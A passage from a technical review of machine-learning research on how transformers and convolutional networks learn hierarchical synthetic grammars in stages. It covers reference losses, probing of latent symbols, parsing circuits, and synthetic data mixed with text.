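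| 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 0.54 |

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on this grammar and on one with $m = 11$. As the training set grew, the final test loss fell in steps that agreed well qualitatively with the predicted sizes and heights. Networks given only the last few tokens stopped improving at the corresponding step, which confirms that each step comes from using a longer stretch of context.

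To test whether the networks represented latent symbols, the team altered the derivation trees and measured how much the internal activations changed. They either replaced a latent symbol with another or kept the symbol and chose a new rule for it, which is like replacing a phrase with a synonym. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, activations in deeper layers stopped changing in response to new rules at about the predicted training-set sizes, but still changed in response to new symbols.

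These results show the effect of the amount of data. Each point on the curve is a separate network trained to the end, as in the experiments of Lavie and colleagues on previous-token attention, so the steps do not mark boundaries between stages of a single run. The theory also assumes that gradient descent finds the correlation-based strategy. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, have since proved that, under mild conditions, a deep convolutional network can learn these grammars efficiently by gradient descent. But their network predicts the root symbol from the whole sequence and is trained one layer at a time, starting at the tokens. The proof shows that a network can learn the tree from the bottom up, but not that it would learn in this order if all its layers were trained together.

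A version of the argument also applies to text, where correlations between characters weaken more smoothly with distance. For Shakespeare's plays, Cagnetta and Wyart estimated that the amount of data needed to exploit a context of $t$ characters grows as $t^{2.8}$, so doubling the usable context takes about seven times as much data. When they used this exponent to rescale the test losses for different context lengths, the losses fell on a single curve.

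### From amounts of data to training steps

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, turned the thresholds into predictions about training time. They generated 128 new sequences at every training step, so the number of sequences seen was proportional to the number of steps. They also replaced the bounds on the loss with exact values, computed for each of 64 grammars and then averaged. The loss of a four-layer transformer trained on four-level grammars with $v = 24$ and $m = 6$ moved from one of these values to the next in the predicted order.

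Measurements of the activations at successive steps confirmed the order. At the first sharp drop in the loss, the last layer stopped responding to any change except one to the token just before the missing one, so the model was relying almost entirely on that neighbour. The layer then began to respond when latent symbols were replaced, first those just above the tokens and later those higher in the tree. After each transition, it became almost insensitive again to a new choice of rule below the symbol. This pattern shows when the model began to track each latent symbol, without relying on the loss curve.

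The architecture determines how far apart the boundaries are. For transformers, each level takes about $m^2$ times as many steps as the one below, as in the original theory. For convolutional networks matched to the tree, the factor beyond the second level is only $m$. With $m = 6$, the factor is 6 instead of 36. This is because a convolutional filter that has learned to recognise a latent symbol in one place recognises it everywhere. The network can then compare the last token directly with latent symbols, which correlate with it more strongly than the tokens below them do.

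To test this explanation, Cagnetta and colleagues trained locally connected networks, which are wired like convolutional networks but have separate weights at each position. Their loss followed that of the convolutional networks for the first two steps. The third step came noticeably later, and from there the curve had the same shape as the transformer's, apart from a constant factor in time. Sharing weights between positions therefore seems to explain why convolutional networks learn the later levels faster. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent slowed the transformer's progress by a constant factor but did not change how its loss approached the final value. The expected order of the boundaries is thus more robust than their timing.

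### Filtering out the upper levels

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) tests which levels a model has learned by comparing its full predictions, not just its loss, with those of exact predictors that use only part of the tree. Each sequence consists of the 16 tokens at the bottom of a binary tree with four levels of rules, and each token is one of four symbols. As in the random hierarchy model, each pair of child symbols can come from only one parent symbol, but here the rules have unequal probabilities and are the same on every level.

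The team constructed the partial predictors by filtering the grammar. At filter level $k$, the program draws the symbols $k$ steps below the root independently of one another, given the root, while keeping each symbol's probability unchanged. It then applies the ordinary rules to generate the levels below. Apart from correlations due to the shared root, tokens are correlated only within blocks of $2^{4-k}$. At $k = 0$ the tree is complete, at $k = 2$ the sequence consists of four blocks of four tokens, and at $k = 4$ the tokens are independent given the root.

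For each filter level, belief propagation calculates the exact probability of a missing symbol by passing probabilities up and down the tree. This gives five reference predictors, each using a different amount of the tree. The team trained a four-layer transformer on unfiltered sequences to fill in one masked token, and measured the KL divergence between its output and each predictor's during training. The transformer's output first came close to the predictor with the strongest filter, then to those with progressively weaker filters, until it nearly matched the exact predictor for unfiltered sequences. The closest predictor at each checkpoint shows how far up the tree the model has got.

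Filtered sequences can also serve as test data. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a transformer to identify the root, its accuracy first rose on all the test sets. It then fell on the most heavily filtered ones while continuing to rise on those with more of the tree intact, because the model had begun to rely on long-range correlations that filtering removes. A fall in accuracy on one of these test sets can therefore signal progress and show when the model starts to use a particular level. On the masked-token task, the accuracies formed a clear staircase, with the model learning the short-range levels first.

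The model learned the levels in sequence even though the grammars of Garnier-Brun and colleagues lack the stepped correlations of the random hierarchy model, so this order of learning does not depend on those steps. The grammars' unequal rule probabilities make it hard to calculate how much data each level needs. Filtering therefore provides reference predictors but does not predict when the model should learn each level. The main results come from a single grammar, although the team found qualitatively similar behaviour in others.

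A transformer does not necessarily need a separate layer for each level. Transformers with fewer than four layers could also identify the root with optimal accuracy, although a single-layer transformer needed much more data. The number of layers therefore does not reliably indicate the number of stages.

### Dense and sparse grammars

The random hierarchy model either allows a rule or forbids it. In the Random Language Model, which the physicist Eric De Giuli introduced in 2019, every possible rule has a random weight, and one parameter determines how unequal the weights are. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta used a version with a fixed binary tree and the same vocabulary of $V$ symbols on every level. The probability that symbol $a$ produces the pair $bc$ is

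$$Q_a(b,c)=\frac{e^{\beta E_{abc}}}{\sum_{b',c'}e^{\beta E_{ab'c'}}},$$

where the program draws each $E_{abc}$ once from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ln $V$. At β = 0, all $V^2$ rules are equally likely. As β rises, more of the probability goes to a few rules. The effective number of rules per symbol is $e^S$, where $S$ is the average entropy of the choice of rule. For large vocabularies, it grows as $V^{2-\beta^2/2}$ up to β = 2 and stays bounded above that. Grammars below this point are dense and those above it are sparse.

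In *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026) worked out where the transitions lie for very large vocabularies. Siblings become correlated when β exceeds about 0.71, some symbols become more frequent than others above 1, and rule use freezes onto a few rules above 2. The dense grammar in the learning experiments has β = 1.2, so it lies beyond the first two transitions. A model could in principle improve a little by learning token frequencies alone, but Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta give no reference loss for that step.

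Their sequences have only four tokens. The root produces two latent symbols, and each of these produces two tokens. A two-layer transformer has to predict the fourth token, $X_4$, from the first three. Besides the uniform loss, ln $V$, there are two reference losses:

$$H_1=H(X_4\mid X_3),\qquad H_2=H(X_4\mid X_1,X_2,X_3).$$

$H_1$ is the lowest possible loss for a predictor that uses only the sibling, and $H_2$ is the lowest possible with the full context. The first two tokens help only through the root, so a model has to learn both levels of the grammar to reach $H_2$. The team calculated both values exactly for every grammar by summing over the latent symbols.

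With the dense grammar, the loss fell to $H_1$, stayed there while training time increased roughly a thousandfold, and then fell to $H_2$. With the sparse grammar (β = 6), it fell from ln $V$ to $H_2$ without a visible plateau at $H_1$. The gap between $H_1$ and $H_2$, relative to the gap between ln $V$ and $H_1$, was larger in the sparse grammar than in the dense one, so the missing plateau can't be explained by the second level having too little effect on the loss.

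The team dated each stage by the step at which the loss was halfway between its starting and final values, and measured how this time grew with vocabulary size. The fitted exponents depend somewhat on the choice of halfway as the threshold.

| β | Time to learn from the sibling | Time to learn from the full context |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (dense) | $V^{1.00\pm0.02}$ | $V^{3.04\pm0.34}$ |
| 2 (transition) | $V^{0.73\pm0.04}$ | $V^{2.06\pm0.37}$ |
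| 6 (sparse) | $V^{0.44\pm0.03}$, one descent | the same descent |

Doubling the vocabulary of the dense grammar therefore doubles the time to the first stage and makes the second take about eight times as long. In the sparse grammar, the same doubling makes the whole descent take only about 1.4 times as long. The exponents for the second stage are less certain because the dense runs with 64 symbols did not finish it within the available training time, and the runs at β = 2 used a smaller model and some of them did not finish.

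### Why rare events can be learned quickly

The first-stage exponents do not come from the hierarchy, because Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found the same growth, $V$ for dense grammars and $\sqrt{V}$ for sparse ones, when the tree had a single level and the model had to predict the second of two tokens from the first. They explained both exponents with a much simpler model, a table with one adjustable score for each pair of tokens, trained with Adam.

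Adam divides the average gradient on each weight by the gradient's recent root-mean-square size. If the gradient is mostly noise, the speed of learning depends on its signal-to-noise ratio. Let μ be the mean gradient on one score for a single sequence and σ its standard deviation. With batch size $B$ and learning rate η, the score moves by about η|μ|√*B*/σ per step. If it has to move a distance $D$, this takes

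$$t^*\approx\frac{D\,\sigma}{\eta\,|\mu|\sqrt B}$$

steps.

In the sparsest case, each latent symbol has one rule, and a legal pair of tokens occurs in about one sequence in $V$. The gradient on its score has magnitude close to 1 in those sequences and close to 0 in the rest, so $\mu$ has magnitude about $1/V$ and $\sigma$ is about $1/\sqrt{V}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore $1/\sqrt{V}$. The scores of legal and illegal pairs have to move apart by order $\ln V$, which takes time proportional to $\sqrt{V} \ln V$.

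In a dense grammar, every pair occurs with a probability of roughly 1/*V*², so σ is about 1/*V*. The uniform starting prediction is already nearly right, and only the small deviations from it produce a signal. If a typical deviation in a pair's probability is $C$, then μ is about $C$, and the score has to move by the relative deviation, $V^2C$. The time is then proportional to

$$\frac{V^2C\times(1/V)}{C}=V.$$

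The learning time for a dense grammar doesn't depend on the size of the correlation, because a weaker correlation gives a weaker signal but also a shorter distance for the score to move. With $V = 100$ symbols, a dense grammar takes about 100 units of time whether the typical relative deviation is 10% or 50%. The sparse grammar takes about 46, which is the distance, ln 100 ≈ 4.6, divided by the signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1. Without Adam's division by the noise, the times would grow as $V^2$ in the dense case and as $V$, up to a logarithmic factor, in the sparse case.

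The derivation requires small batches. With two sequences per batch, the table of scores matched both predictions. The transformers used batches of 64 or 128, which is too large for the assumption to hold in the sparse grammars with small vocabularies, so the team treats the argument there as a heuristic. The approximation is borderline even for the dense grammar. The argument also covers only the start of the first descent and does not explain why the second stage takes a time proportional to $V^3$. The team leaves open whether Cagnetta and Wyart's correlation mechanism explains it.

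### Two levels without two boundaries

A grammar with two known levels can thus produce one boundary or two. We should expect two in the loss only if the curve levels off near $H_1$. In a sparse grammar, the loss falls in a single descent, so an experimenter who expects a boundary for every level would wrongly conclude that a detector that finds one boundary has missed another. The halfway dates do not prevent this mistake, because the loss passes halfway to $H_1$ and later halfway from $H_1$ to $H_2$ even if it falls smoothly through both values. The method therefore always gives two dates.

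The formula for the random hierarchy model is consistent with this. Successive thresholds differ by a factor of $m^2$, which grows with the number of rules per symbol. The two sources are too different for the formula to predict the times in the Random Language Model, but in both, successive levels are learned further apart when each symbol has more rules.

Sparsity also determines whether a second layer is useful. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained one-layer and two-layer transformers on the same grammars. At β = 2, the one-layer models matched the two-layer models at first, but their loss stalled above $H_2$. At β = 6, they did essentially as well as the two-layer models throughout. Removing a layer therefore does not reliably remove a stage in a sparse grammar, although it prevents the second drop on the Markov chains of Edelman and colleagues.

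### Broad categories before narrow ones

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, report what looks like the opposite order, with the most global patterns learned first. In their artificial language, each sentence contains one token from each of four categories, in the order M, N, P, Q. Each category has 40 tokens. N, P and Q each have two halves, and the halves of P and Q are divided again into groups of ten. Only a token from the matching Q group can follow a token from a P group. A filler token at the beginning or end of each sentence prevents the model from relying on absolute position.

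The team trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head and saved it every 1,000 steps. Its token vectors had separated into the broad categories P and Q by step 24,000, into halves by step 69,000 and into groups of ten by step 134,000. In 100 further models, the probabilities assigned to the correct category, half and group at the Q position also rose in that order. The result was the same for six arrangements of the categories, with Q always last.

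"Global" means something different here than in the random hierarchy model, where the higher levels connect tokens that are far apart and the trained model learns them last because their correlations are weak. In the language of Wang and colleagues, the levels are nested classes of tokens, and the broadest class is the least specific description of the next token. With the original word order, the P token alone determines the correct group of Q, so learning finer distinctions does not require a longer context or any latent symbols.

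The reference losses make the order unsurprising. Guessing uniformly among all 170 tokens gives a loss of 5.14 nats. Knowing that the next token belongs to Q lowers this to ln 40, or 3.69, knowing the right half lowers it to 3.00, and knowing the right group lowers it to 2.30. The first distinction therefore reduces the loss by 1.45 nats and each of the others by 0.69. All 40 P tokens also provide evidence for the first distinction, but only ten provide evidence for any one group's pairing. The broadest distinction has the strongest signal, as the shortest-range correlation does in the random hierarchy model.

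The probability measure also favours this result. Every token in the correct group is also in the correct half and category, so the category's probability can never be lower than the group's. If the threshold is the same for both, the category can never have the later onset date. The measure can therefore show that the model learned the levels at different times, but it could not have shown the reverse order.

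The individual predictions are better evidence. At step 15,000, after a P token from one group, one model ranked Q tokens in all of the top 40 places but mixed the four groups of Q together. It had learned the category before it could tell the groups apart, and it gave some combinations that never occur a higher probability than others that do. The separation of the token vectors also supports the claim, though its timing comes from one run and a two-dimensional projection. Each token's vector had only four numbers, and the team did not test other sizes. A wider model might learn the groups sooner, or learn several levels at once.

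## Grammars with varying trees: dating a parsing circuit

With a fixed tree, a model never has to work out where one constituent (the tokens below a single latent symbol) ends and the next begins. When the tree's shape varies, the same three tokens can form one constituent in one sentence and be split between two in another. The model then has to work out the tree's shape and its latent symbols at the same time. Trying every shape soon becomes impractical as trees get deeper. If each symbol can produce two or three others, there are 12 tree shapes with two levels of rules and 1,872 with three.

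### Parsing a five-token string

The inside-outside algorithm, which J. K. Baker published in 1979, gives the best possible prediction of a missing token when the grammar's rules and probabilities are known. It uses dynamic programming, solving each subproblem once and reusing the answer, so it doesn't have to go through the possible trees one by one.

In one example grammar, *sentence* becomes P R, Q P or U T, each with probability 1/3. The other symbols have one rule each: P → *a b*, Q → *a b c*, R → *c d e*, T → *d f* and U → *b a c*. The model has read *a b c d* and has to predict the fifth token.

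The inside pass works upwards from the tokens and records every constituent that could cover each stretch of the string. P could cover tokens 1–2, and Q could cover tokens 1–3. If the missing token is *e*, R could cover tokens 3–5. If it is *f*, T could cover tokens 4–5. The string can therefore be divided as P R or Q T, and both look valid locally.

The outside pass works downwards from the root and scores how well each candidate fits the rest of the sentence. R fits, because *sentence* can become P R and P covers the first two tokens. T can only follow U, but the first three tokens are *a b c*, which U cannot produce. The algorithm therefore discards T, and the fifth token must be *e*. A predictor that uses only the last two tokens, *c d*, cannot rule out *f*, because *e* and *f* follow *c d* equally often in this language. Its loss here is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the full algorithm's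 is zero.

In general, the inside probability $M_{ij}[z]$ is the probability that symbol $z$ produces exactly the tokens from $i$ to $j$. For rules with two children it is

$$M_{ij}[z]=\sum_{k}\sum_{x,y}R(z\to xy)\,M_{ik}[x]\,M_{k+1,j}[y],$$

where $R$ is the probability of the rule and $k$ is the last token of the left child. In a fixed tree $k$ is known, while here the algorithm has to sum over every possible value. The outside probability $O$ of a constituent $y$ that runs from $k$ to the last token, $n$, is

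$$O_{kn}[y]=\sum_{i<k}\sum_{z,x}O_{in}[z]\,R(z\to xy)\,M_{i,k-1}[x].$$

In the example, it is 1/3 × 1 for R and 1/3 × 0 for T. Rules with three children add a second split point to both sums.

Transformers can represent grammars of this general kind. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that gives almost no probability to impossible next words. It has as many attention layers as the grammar has levels, with a separate head in every layer for each tree shape. The theorem assumes that all rules for a given symbol have the same length, so it does not cover symbols that can produce either two or three others. Even if it did, the construction would need 1,872 heads per layer, one for each shape. The trained models described below have only 16 per layer, so they must use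 a solution that needs fewer heads. The paper's construction also does not show whether or when training would find a solution like it.

### What a finished model contains

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 12-layer transformers on grammars with six levels of rules, each producing two or three symbols. Most sentences had more than 200 tokens. In the harder grammars, every level below the root had only three symbols, which made short strings very ambiguous.

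After training, linear probes could identify the latent symbols above each token from the last layer's activations. In the hardest grammar, probes of the standard model were 100% accurate for the symbols directly above the tokens and 86% accurate for those just below the root. The same kind of probe reached 71% and 69% on an untrained network, so only the accuracy above those baselines is evidence of learning. The model stored information about a constituent mostly at or next to the constituent's last token, the first position where a left-to-right model has seen the whole constituent.

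The attention patterns also resembled dynamic programming. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention at each distance to remove any general preference for nearby tokens. The remaining attention was strongest from the end of one constituent to the end of the adjacent one. The inside pass needs this kind of link. To combine a constituent over tokens 1–3 with one over tokens 4–5, position 5 has to retrieve what the model stored at position 3.

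The evidence that the model stores the symbols is stronger than the evidence that it needs this attention pattern. Another transformer in the same study had attention weights that depended only on the distance between tokens, so it could not attend selectively to the ends of constituents. It learned the hardest grammar better than the standard model did, and probes recovered its latent symbols at least as well. The best model, which could also attend by content, had about half the error of the distance-only model, measured by KL divergence. Attention to constituent ends may therefore improve the predictions without being the main way the model parses.

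Probing a finished model can't show whether it learned all the levels together or one after another, or whether a circuit it relied on earlier has disappeared. Allen-Zhu and Li also ran their probes every 2,500 steps during training, and the probe accuracies for the standard model give the following onset dates.

| Latent level, counting up from the tokens | 80% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
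| 1 | by step 2,500 | by step 2,500 |
| 2 | by step 2,500 | step 5,000 |
| 3 | step 10,000 | step 22,500 |
| 4 | step 35,000 | not reached |
| 5 | step 47,500 | not reached |

The model learned the lower levels first, as with fixed trees, but the accuracies rose gradually and the dates depend heavily on the threshold. A single threshold is also easier to reach at some levels than at others, because an untrained network already reaches 69% accuracy at level 5 but only 45% at level 3. Accuracy at level 3 was still rising while the model learned levels 4 and 5. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that training the deeper layers helps correct what the earlier layers have learned. They did not calculate a reference loss for each level, so these dates cannot be matched to plateaus in the loss.

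### Reference losses when the tree varies

*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (Parley) supplied such values for a smaller grammar. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) had introduced this type of grammar, which extends the random hierarchy model to varying trees. Each level has $v$ symbols, and each latent symbol has $fv$ binary rules and $fv^2$ ternary rules, drawn at random. As with fixed trees, $f$ is the share of possible pairs or triples that the rules allow, and no two symbols on a level can produce the same pair or triple.

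Parley's experiments used three levels of rules, $v=8$ and $f=1/4$, which gives each symbol 2 binary and 16 ternary rules. Binary and ternary rules were equally likely, and sentences had 8 to 27 tokens. The transformers learned to predict only the last token of each sentence.

Parley measured the loss on sentences in which every rule is ternary, the hardest shape to learn. Such a sentence requires 13 ternary choices in a row, so only one training sentence in 8,192 is of this kind. With 128 new sentences per step, training would include about 16 of them by step 1,024 and about 33,000 by step 2,097,152. The grammar can produce some 10¹⁶ of them, so a low test loss must come from learning the rules.

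Guessing uniformly gives a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Now suppose a model uses only the two tokens before the missing one and knows that the last rule is ternary. On average, $vf=2$ tokens complete a legal triple, and the loss is approximately

$$\ln(vf)=\ln 2=0.69 .$$

When the tree varies, the last two tokens could instead be a binary constituent, with the token before them belonging to a different one. That possibility allows another two candidates on average. Four distinct candidates would give a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Some tokens are legal under both readings, though, and these get double weight, which lowers the loss by $f\ln 2=0.17$. The result is

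$$\ln(vf)+(1-f)\ln 2=1.21 .$$

Both formulas assume that $vf$ is large, but here it is only 2. Parley found that the value for varying trees agrees well with measurements on sampled grammars. Without the approximation, the same derivation gives about 1.31 and 0.91 instead of 1.21 and 0.69, because the number of candidates varies between contexts. Experimenters who identify stages by plateau height should calculate these values for the actual grammar.

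For the later stages, Parley ran the inside-outside algorithm with the true rules at the lowest levels and an average over all possible rules above them. The resulting loss is almost the same as for a fixed tree because, at this value of $f$, the rules nearly always determine the shape of the tree, and a model that has learned them can infer it with little added loss. Cagnetta and Wyart's recursion for fixed trees, starting from two candidates, gives a loss of about 0.35 nats with two levels of rules and 0.26 with all three. The last drop is therefore only about 0.1 nats, which is hard to detect from the loss.

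### The latent symbol behind each stage

The test loss fell in steps that matched these predictions. Parley then chose one checkpoint from each stage and trained linear probes to identify three latent symbols.

| Stage | Checkpoint (step) | Structure used | Approximate loss (nats) | Newly decodable symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | last two tokens, type of rule unknown | 1.21 | – |
| 1b | 16,384 | last two tokens, rule known to be ternary | 0.69 | the one above tokens 22–24 |
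| 2 | 262,144 | lowest two levels of rules | 0.35 | the one above tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | all three levels | 0.26 | the one above tokens 1–9 |

Each symbol gives the model the information it needs to reach the next reference loss. In stage 1a, the model cannot tell whether the last rule is binary or ternary. If tokens 22–24 form a legal triple, the last three tokens are probably a triple too, because two triples in a row would rarely look legal by chance. Recognising tokens 22–24 as a triple therefore lets the model apply the right rule in stage 1b, even though it still predicts from the last two tokens.

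In stage 2, the model uses the rule one level up, which produced the last three triples. For this it also needs the symbol above tokens 19–21. The root rule divides the sentence into three blocks of nine tokens, so stage 3 requires the symbol above the first block.

Parley also trained probes to predict the last token from each layer's activations, to test where in the network the prediction forms. In the early stages, nearly all the improvement in the prediction came from the first few layers. By stage 3, the models with 6 and 12 layers had developed what Parley calls an encoder-decoder structure. From the middle of the network onwards, probes could identify the symbol above the first nine tokens, and the second half of the network gradually refined the prediction. This resembles an inside pass followed by an outside pass. In a three-layer model trained only on ternary trees, by contrast,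 each layer completed one more level of the tree, and the prediction was optimal after the third layer.

Three-layer models trained on varying trees never fully converged to the final loss, despite greater width, about ten million training steps and a search over optimiser settings. This suggests that varying trees need extra depth for the outside pass. It also limits the use of plateau heights as evidence, because the reference losses for two and three levels of rules are nearly the same for fixed and varying trees, even though the model reaches them by different computations.

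The probes tie latent symbols to stages but do not date them closely. They cover only one checkpoint per stage, so the symbol above tokens 19–21 could have become decodable at any point between steps 16,384 and 262,144, a 16-fold range. That could have happened well before the loss dropped or during the drop. Finding out would require probing many checkpoints around each drop. The probes also show only that the information is present. Parley did not remove a symbol from the activations to test whether the prediction got worse.

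The plateaus appear in the test loss on one tree shape, while the training loss averages over all 1,872 shapes. Sentences with more binary rules should be easier, because the model has fewer of those rules to learn for each symbol. A detector that uses the training loss may therefore show the boundaries at different steps or less sharply.

### When parts of a grammar improve together

Predicting only the last token may itself make the stages more distinct. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained small transformers to predict every token and found no such sequence. They divided each grammar into subgrammars, each consisting of everything that a given latent symbol can produce. If the root produces the subgrammars $A_1,\dots,A_k$, the KL divergence from the true distribution $P$ to the model's distribution $Q$ splits into a sum:

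$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}D(P\,\|\,Q)_{A_i}.$$

Each term is the model's error on one subgrammar, averaged over the contexts where that subgrammar occurs. The equation holds at every step of training and applies recursively within each subgrammar. In the experiments, all the terms fell together, including those for nested subgrammars.

The equation would hold even if a model reduced one term to zero before starting on the next, so it does not imply that models learn in parallel. Schulz and colleagues proved that learning is parallel if a training step that improves performance on one subgrammar never worsens it on another. They believe that their models met this condition, perhaps because the networks were large for such small grammars, but they did not test whether they did.

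*Unraveling Syntax* contrasts this result with the staged learning that Cagnetta and Wyart found, and points to two differences in the data. The fixed-tree grammars had no recursion, and the model predicted only the last token. All the grammars in *Unraveling Syntax* were also unambiguous, so the models never had to choose between competing trees as Parley's did. Nobody has yet changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which of them produces the stages.

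Recursion also affects the size of a drop in the loss. Suppose a symbol produces a single token with probability $p$ and otherwise two copies of itself joined by *and*. If the model handles the symbol equally well in every context, its total error is proportional to $1/(2p-1)$, which is 1.25 at $p=0.9$ and 5 at $p=0.6$. The same improvement in a single rule therefore lowers the loss four times as much in the more recursive grammar, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned more.

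A low average loss can also hide a failure on deeply nested strings, which are rare in the training data. On a grammar of nested parentheses, a trained model stayed accurate on longer contexts of the same depth, but its error rose as the nesting got deeper. The date at which a model counts as having learned the rule therefore depends on how deeply nested the test strings are.

### Grammar first, then which words go together

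Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, found clearer phases in a language with two kinds of structure. A context-free grammar generates a sequence of parts of speech, and further constraints determine which words can fill it. For example, a telephone cannot walk. These constraints make the language context-sensitive. The main version has 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. The model learned to write sentences freely, unscramble them and build them from given words.

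After about 100 training steps, most of the model's sentences were grammatical. At about 1,000 steps, accuracy on the constraints that link subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost zero to nearly perfect. Accuracy on descriptive properties stayed near 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, until roughly 10,000 steps. It then began to rise and eventually reached 30–35%. Memorising the pairs in the training data could account for at most about 20%, so the model had begun to infer pairs it had never seen.

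The order partly results from how the team measured it, because they tested the word constraints on the model's own sentences, and a model that cannot yet form a sentence will fail that test. The loss gives some independent evidence. It fell on all three tasks at about 1,000 steps, although the total loss fell more smoothly. At the start of the last phase, the losses for unscrambling and building sentences fell slightly.

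The explanation for the last phase treats nouns and properties as points in a network and links each noun to the properties it occurs with in the data. At first the links form many small clusters. As more appear, the clusters suddenly merge into one large cluster, a transition known as percolation. For $E$ nouns and $K$ properties linked at random, this happens at about $\sqrt{EK}$ links. A class in the main experiment has 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, so about 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs would be enough. Once a noun and a property are in the same cluster, the model has indirect evidence that they belong to the same class.

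The theory predicts how the transition shifts when the language changes, but the number of links alone doesn't determine the training step, because the model may need to see each pair many times. The experiment that tests this prediction is a useful control for stage detectors. When Lubana and colleagues added more descriptive properties, the last phase started later, while the other two started at nearly the same time as before. A detector that had found the right boundaries should give a later date for the last phase and nearly the same dates for the other two.

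### Two rules that fit the same sentences

A model can also change from one rule to another when both predict the training examples correctly. Linguists have long studied this using question formation. To turn "the dog will chase the cats that can swim" into a question, a model could move the first auxiliary verb to the front (a linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (a hierarchical rule). Both give "will the dog chase the cats that can swim?" In "the dog that can swim will sleep", only the hierarchical rule correctly moves *will*. If all the training questions fit both rules, sentences like this one show which rule the model has learned.

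Transformers can learn the hierarchical rule, but very late in training. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained models of different depths on such data for 300,000 steps. When accuracy on familiar sentence types stopped improving, the best models were right on fewer than 40% of the revealing sentences on average. By the end of training they were right on almost 90%. Such long delays are called grokking. Most models of intermediate depth learned the rule, but very shallow and very deep ones usually did not.

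Murty and colleagues also measured, every 3,000 steps, how closely a tree could approximate each model's internal computation. The score was highest at the depth that generalised best, but it rose during training in all the models, and the best-fitting trees moved closer to the correct syntax even in models that never learned the hierarchical rule. These measurements are therefore not enough to show when the change in behaviour happened.

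Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, searched for the two rules inside the network. At checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, they switched off attention heads, leaving all other weights unchanged, until the remaining subnetwork followed one of the rules. They could find a subnetwork for the linear rule from about step 6,000 and one for the hierarchical rule from about step 9,000. At step 9,000 the full model got only 5% of the revealing sentences right, while the hierarchical subnetwork got them all right. They could still find both subnetworks for most of the rest of training, so the model's behaviour changed because the balance between two existing mechanisms shifted.

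The date of 9,000 depends on the search, which used 100 revealing sentences to decide which heads to keep. The same search failed on untrained networks, so it did not create the rule by itself. But in a partly trained network, it may have combined useful heads that the full model did not yet use together. Changing the data gives stronger evidence. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 sentences that only the hierarchical rule explains, the full model generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and searches with 128 different settings found no linear subnetwork. Training on sentences that favour the linear rule prevented the hierarchical subnetwork from forming.

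These paired runs can test detectors that do not rely on the loss. With ambiguous data, both rules give the right question for every training sentence, so the training loss may hardly change when the model switches from one rule to the other. A detector that tracks the weights might still detect the switch. If it does, it should find nothing comparable in the runs where the added sentences have removed the linear rule. The pruning search can also miss a mechanism. It found neither subnetwork in models with one head per layer, although these models generalised better on average than models with four.

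## Synthetic sequences mixed with text

The experiments described so far train a model on either text or a synthetic source. They don't show whether the same circuits form in the same order when a model also has to learn a natural language. Researchers have combined the two kinds of data by inserting synthetic sequences into a stream of text, training on synthetic data before text, or writing a grammar rich enough to replace text.

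Inserted sequences keep their known structure, so the experimenter can still calculate a reference loss for them at every checkpoint. But the model can also learn an induction head from the surrounding text, so when the head forms in a mixture depends on the text, the inserted sequences and the ratio between them. The experimenter needs a control run on text alone to find out what the insertions changed.

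When synthetic data comes first, learning stages in that phase can be dated as reliably as in a purely synthetic run, but once the text begins, the list of things to learn is no longer known. Although the time of the switch is known exactly, a stage detector could report this change in the data as a stage even if the model's way of predicting had not yet changed. A grammar-generated corpus keeps the derivation trees known throughout training, but it means comparing two models trained on different data, which is indirect. Sampling a synthetic source's transition probabilities from web text, as in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, is a compromise between a grammar and real text.

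### Copying snippets in a text stream

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, inserted short copying exercises into The Pile, a large text collection. Each snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. In another version the tokens return in reverse order, and in a third a coin toss decides the direction for each snippet. Before each passage of text, the program inserted a snippet with probability

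$$m(t)=0.5\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right),$$

where $t$ is the number of text tokens so far and $T$ is the total for the run. The probability falls steadily from 50% to zero and averages 25%, or one snippet for every four passages. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps with the same amount of computation, so the snippets displaced some of the text.

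Sabry and Belz examined the attention heads only at the end of training, so their results do not show when the heads formed. When they describe induction heads as emerging earlier, they mean in earlier layers. The answer in a forward snippet is always exactly 20 positions back, so a head could copy it without matching any tokens. Such a head would score poorly on their test sequences, which repeat a span of 500 tokens.

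The effect of the snippets depended on model size. With snippets, induction heads appeared about three layers earlier than in the text-only model at 0.13 billion parameters and about two layers earlier at 0.5 billion. At 1 billion, the text-only model had the earlier peak, around layers 10 and 11. The team also counted the layers whose top-scoring head had a positive score. In the best-performing snippet models, this count rose from 3 to 5 at the smallest size and from 7 to 8 at the middle size, but fell from 12 to 6 at the largest. The paper's conclusion that snippets reliably increase induction activity fits the two smaller sizes better than the largest.

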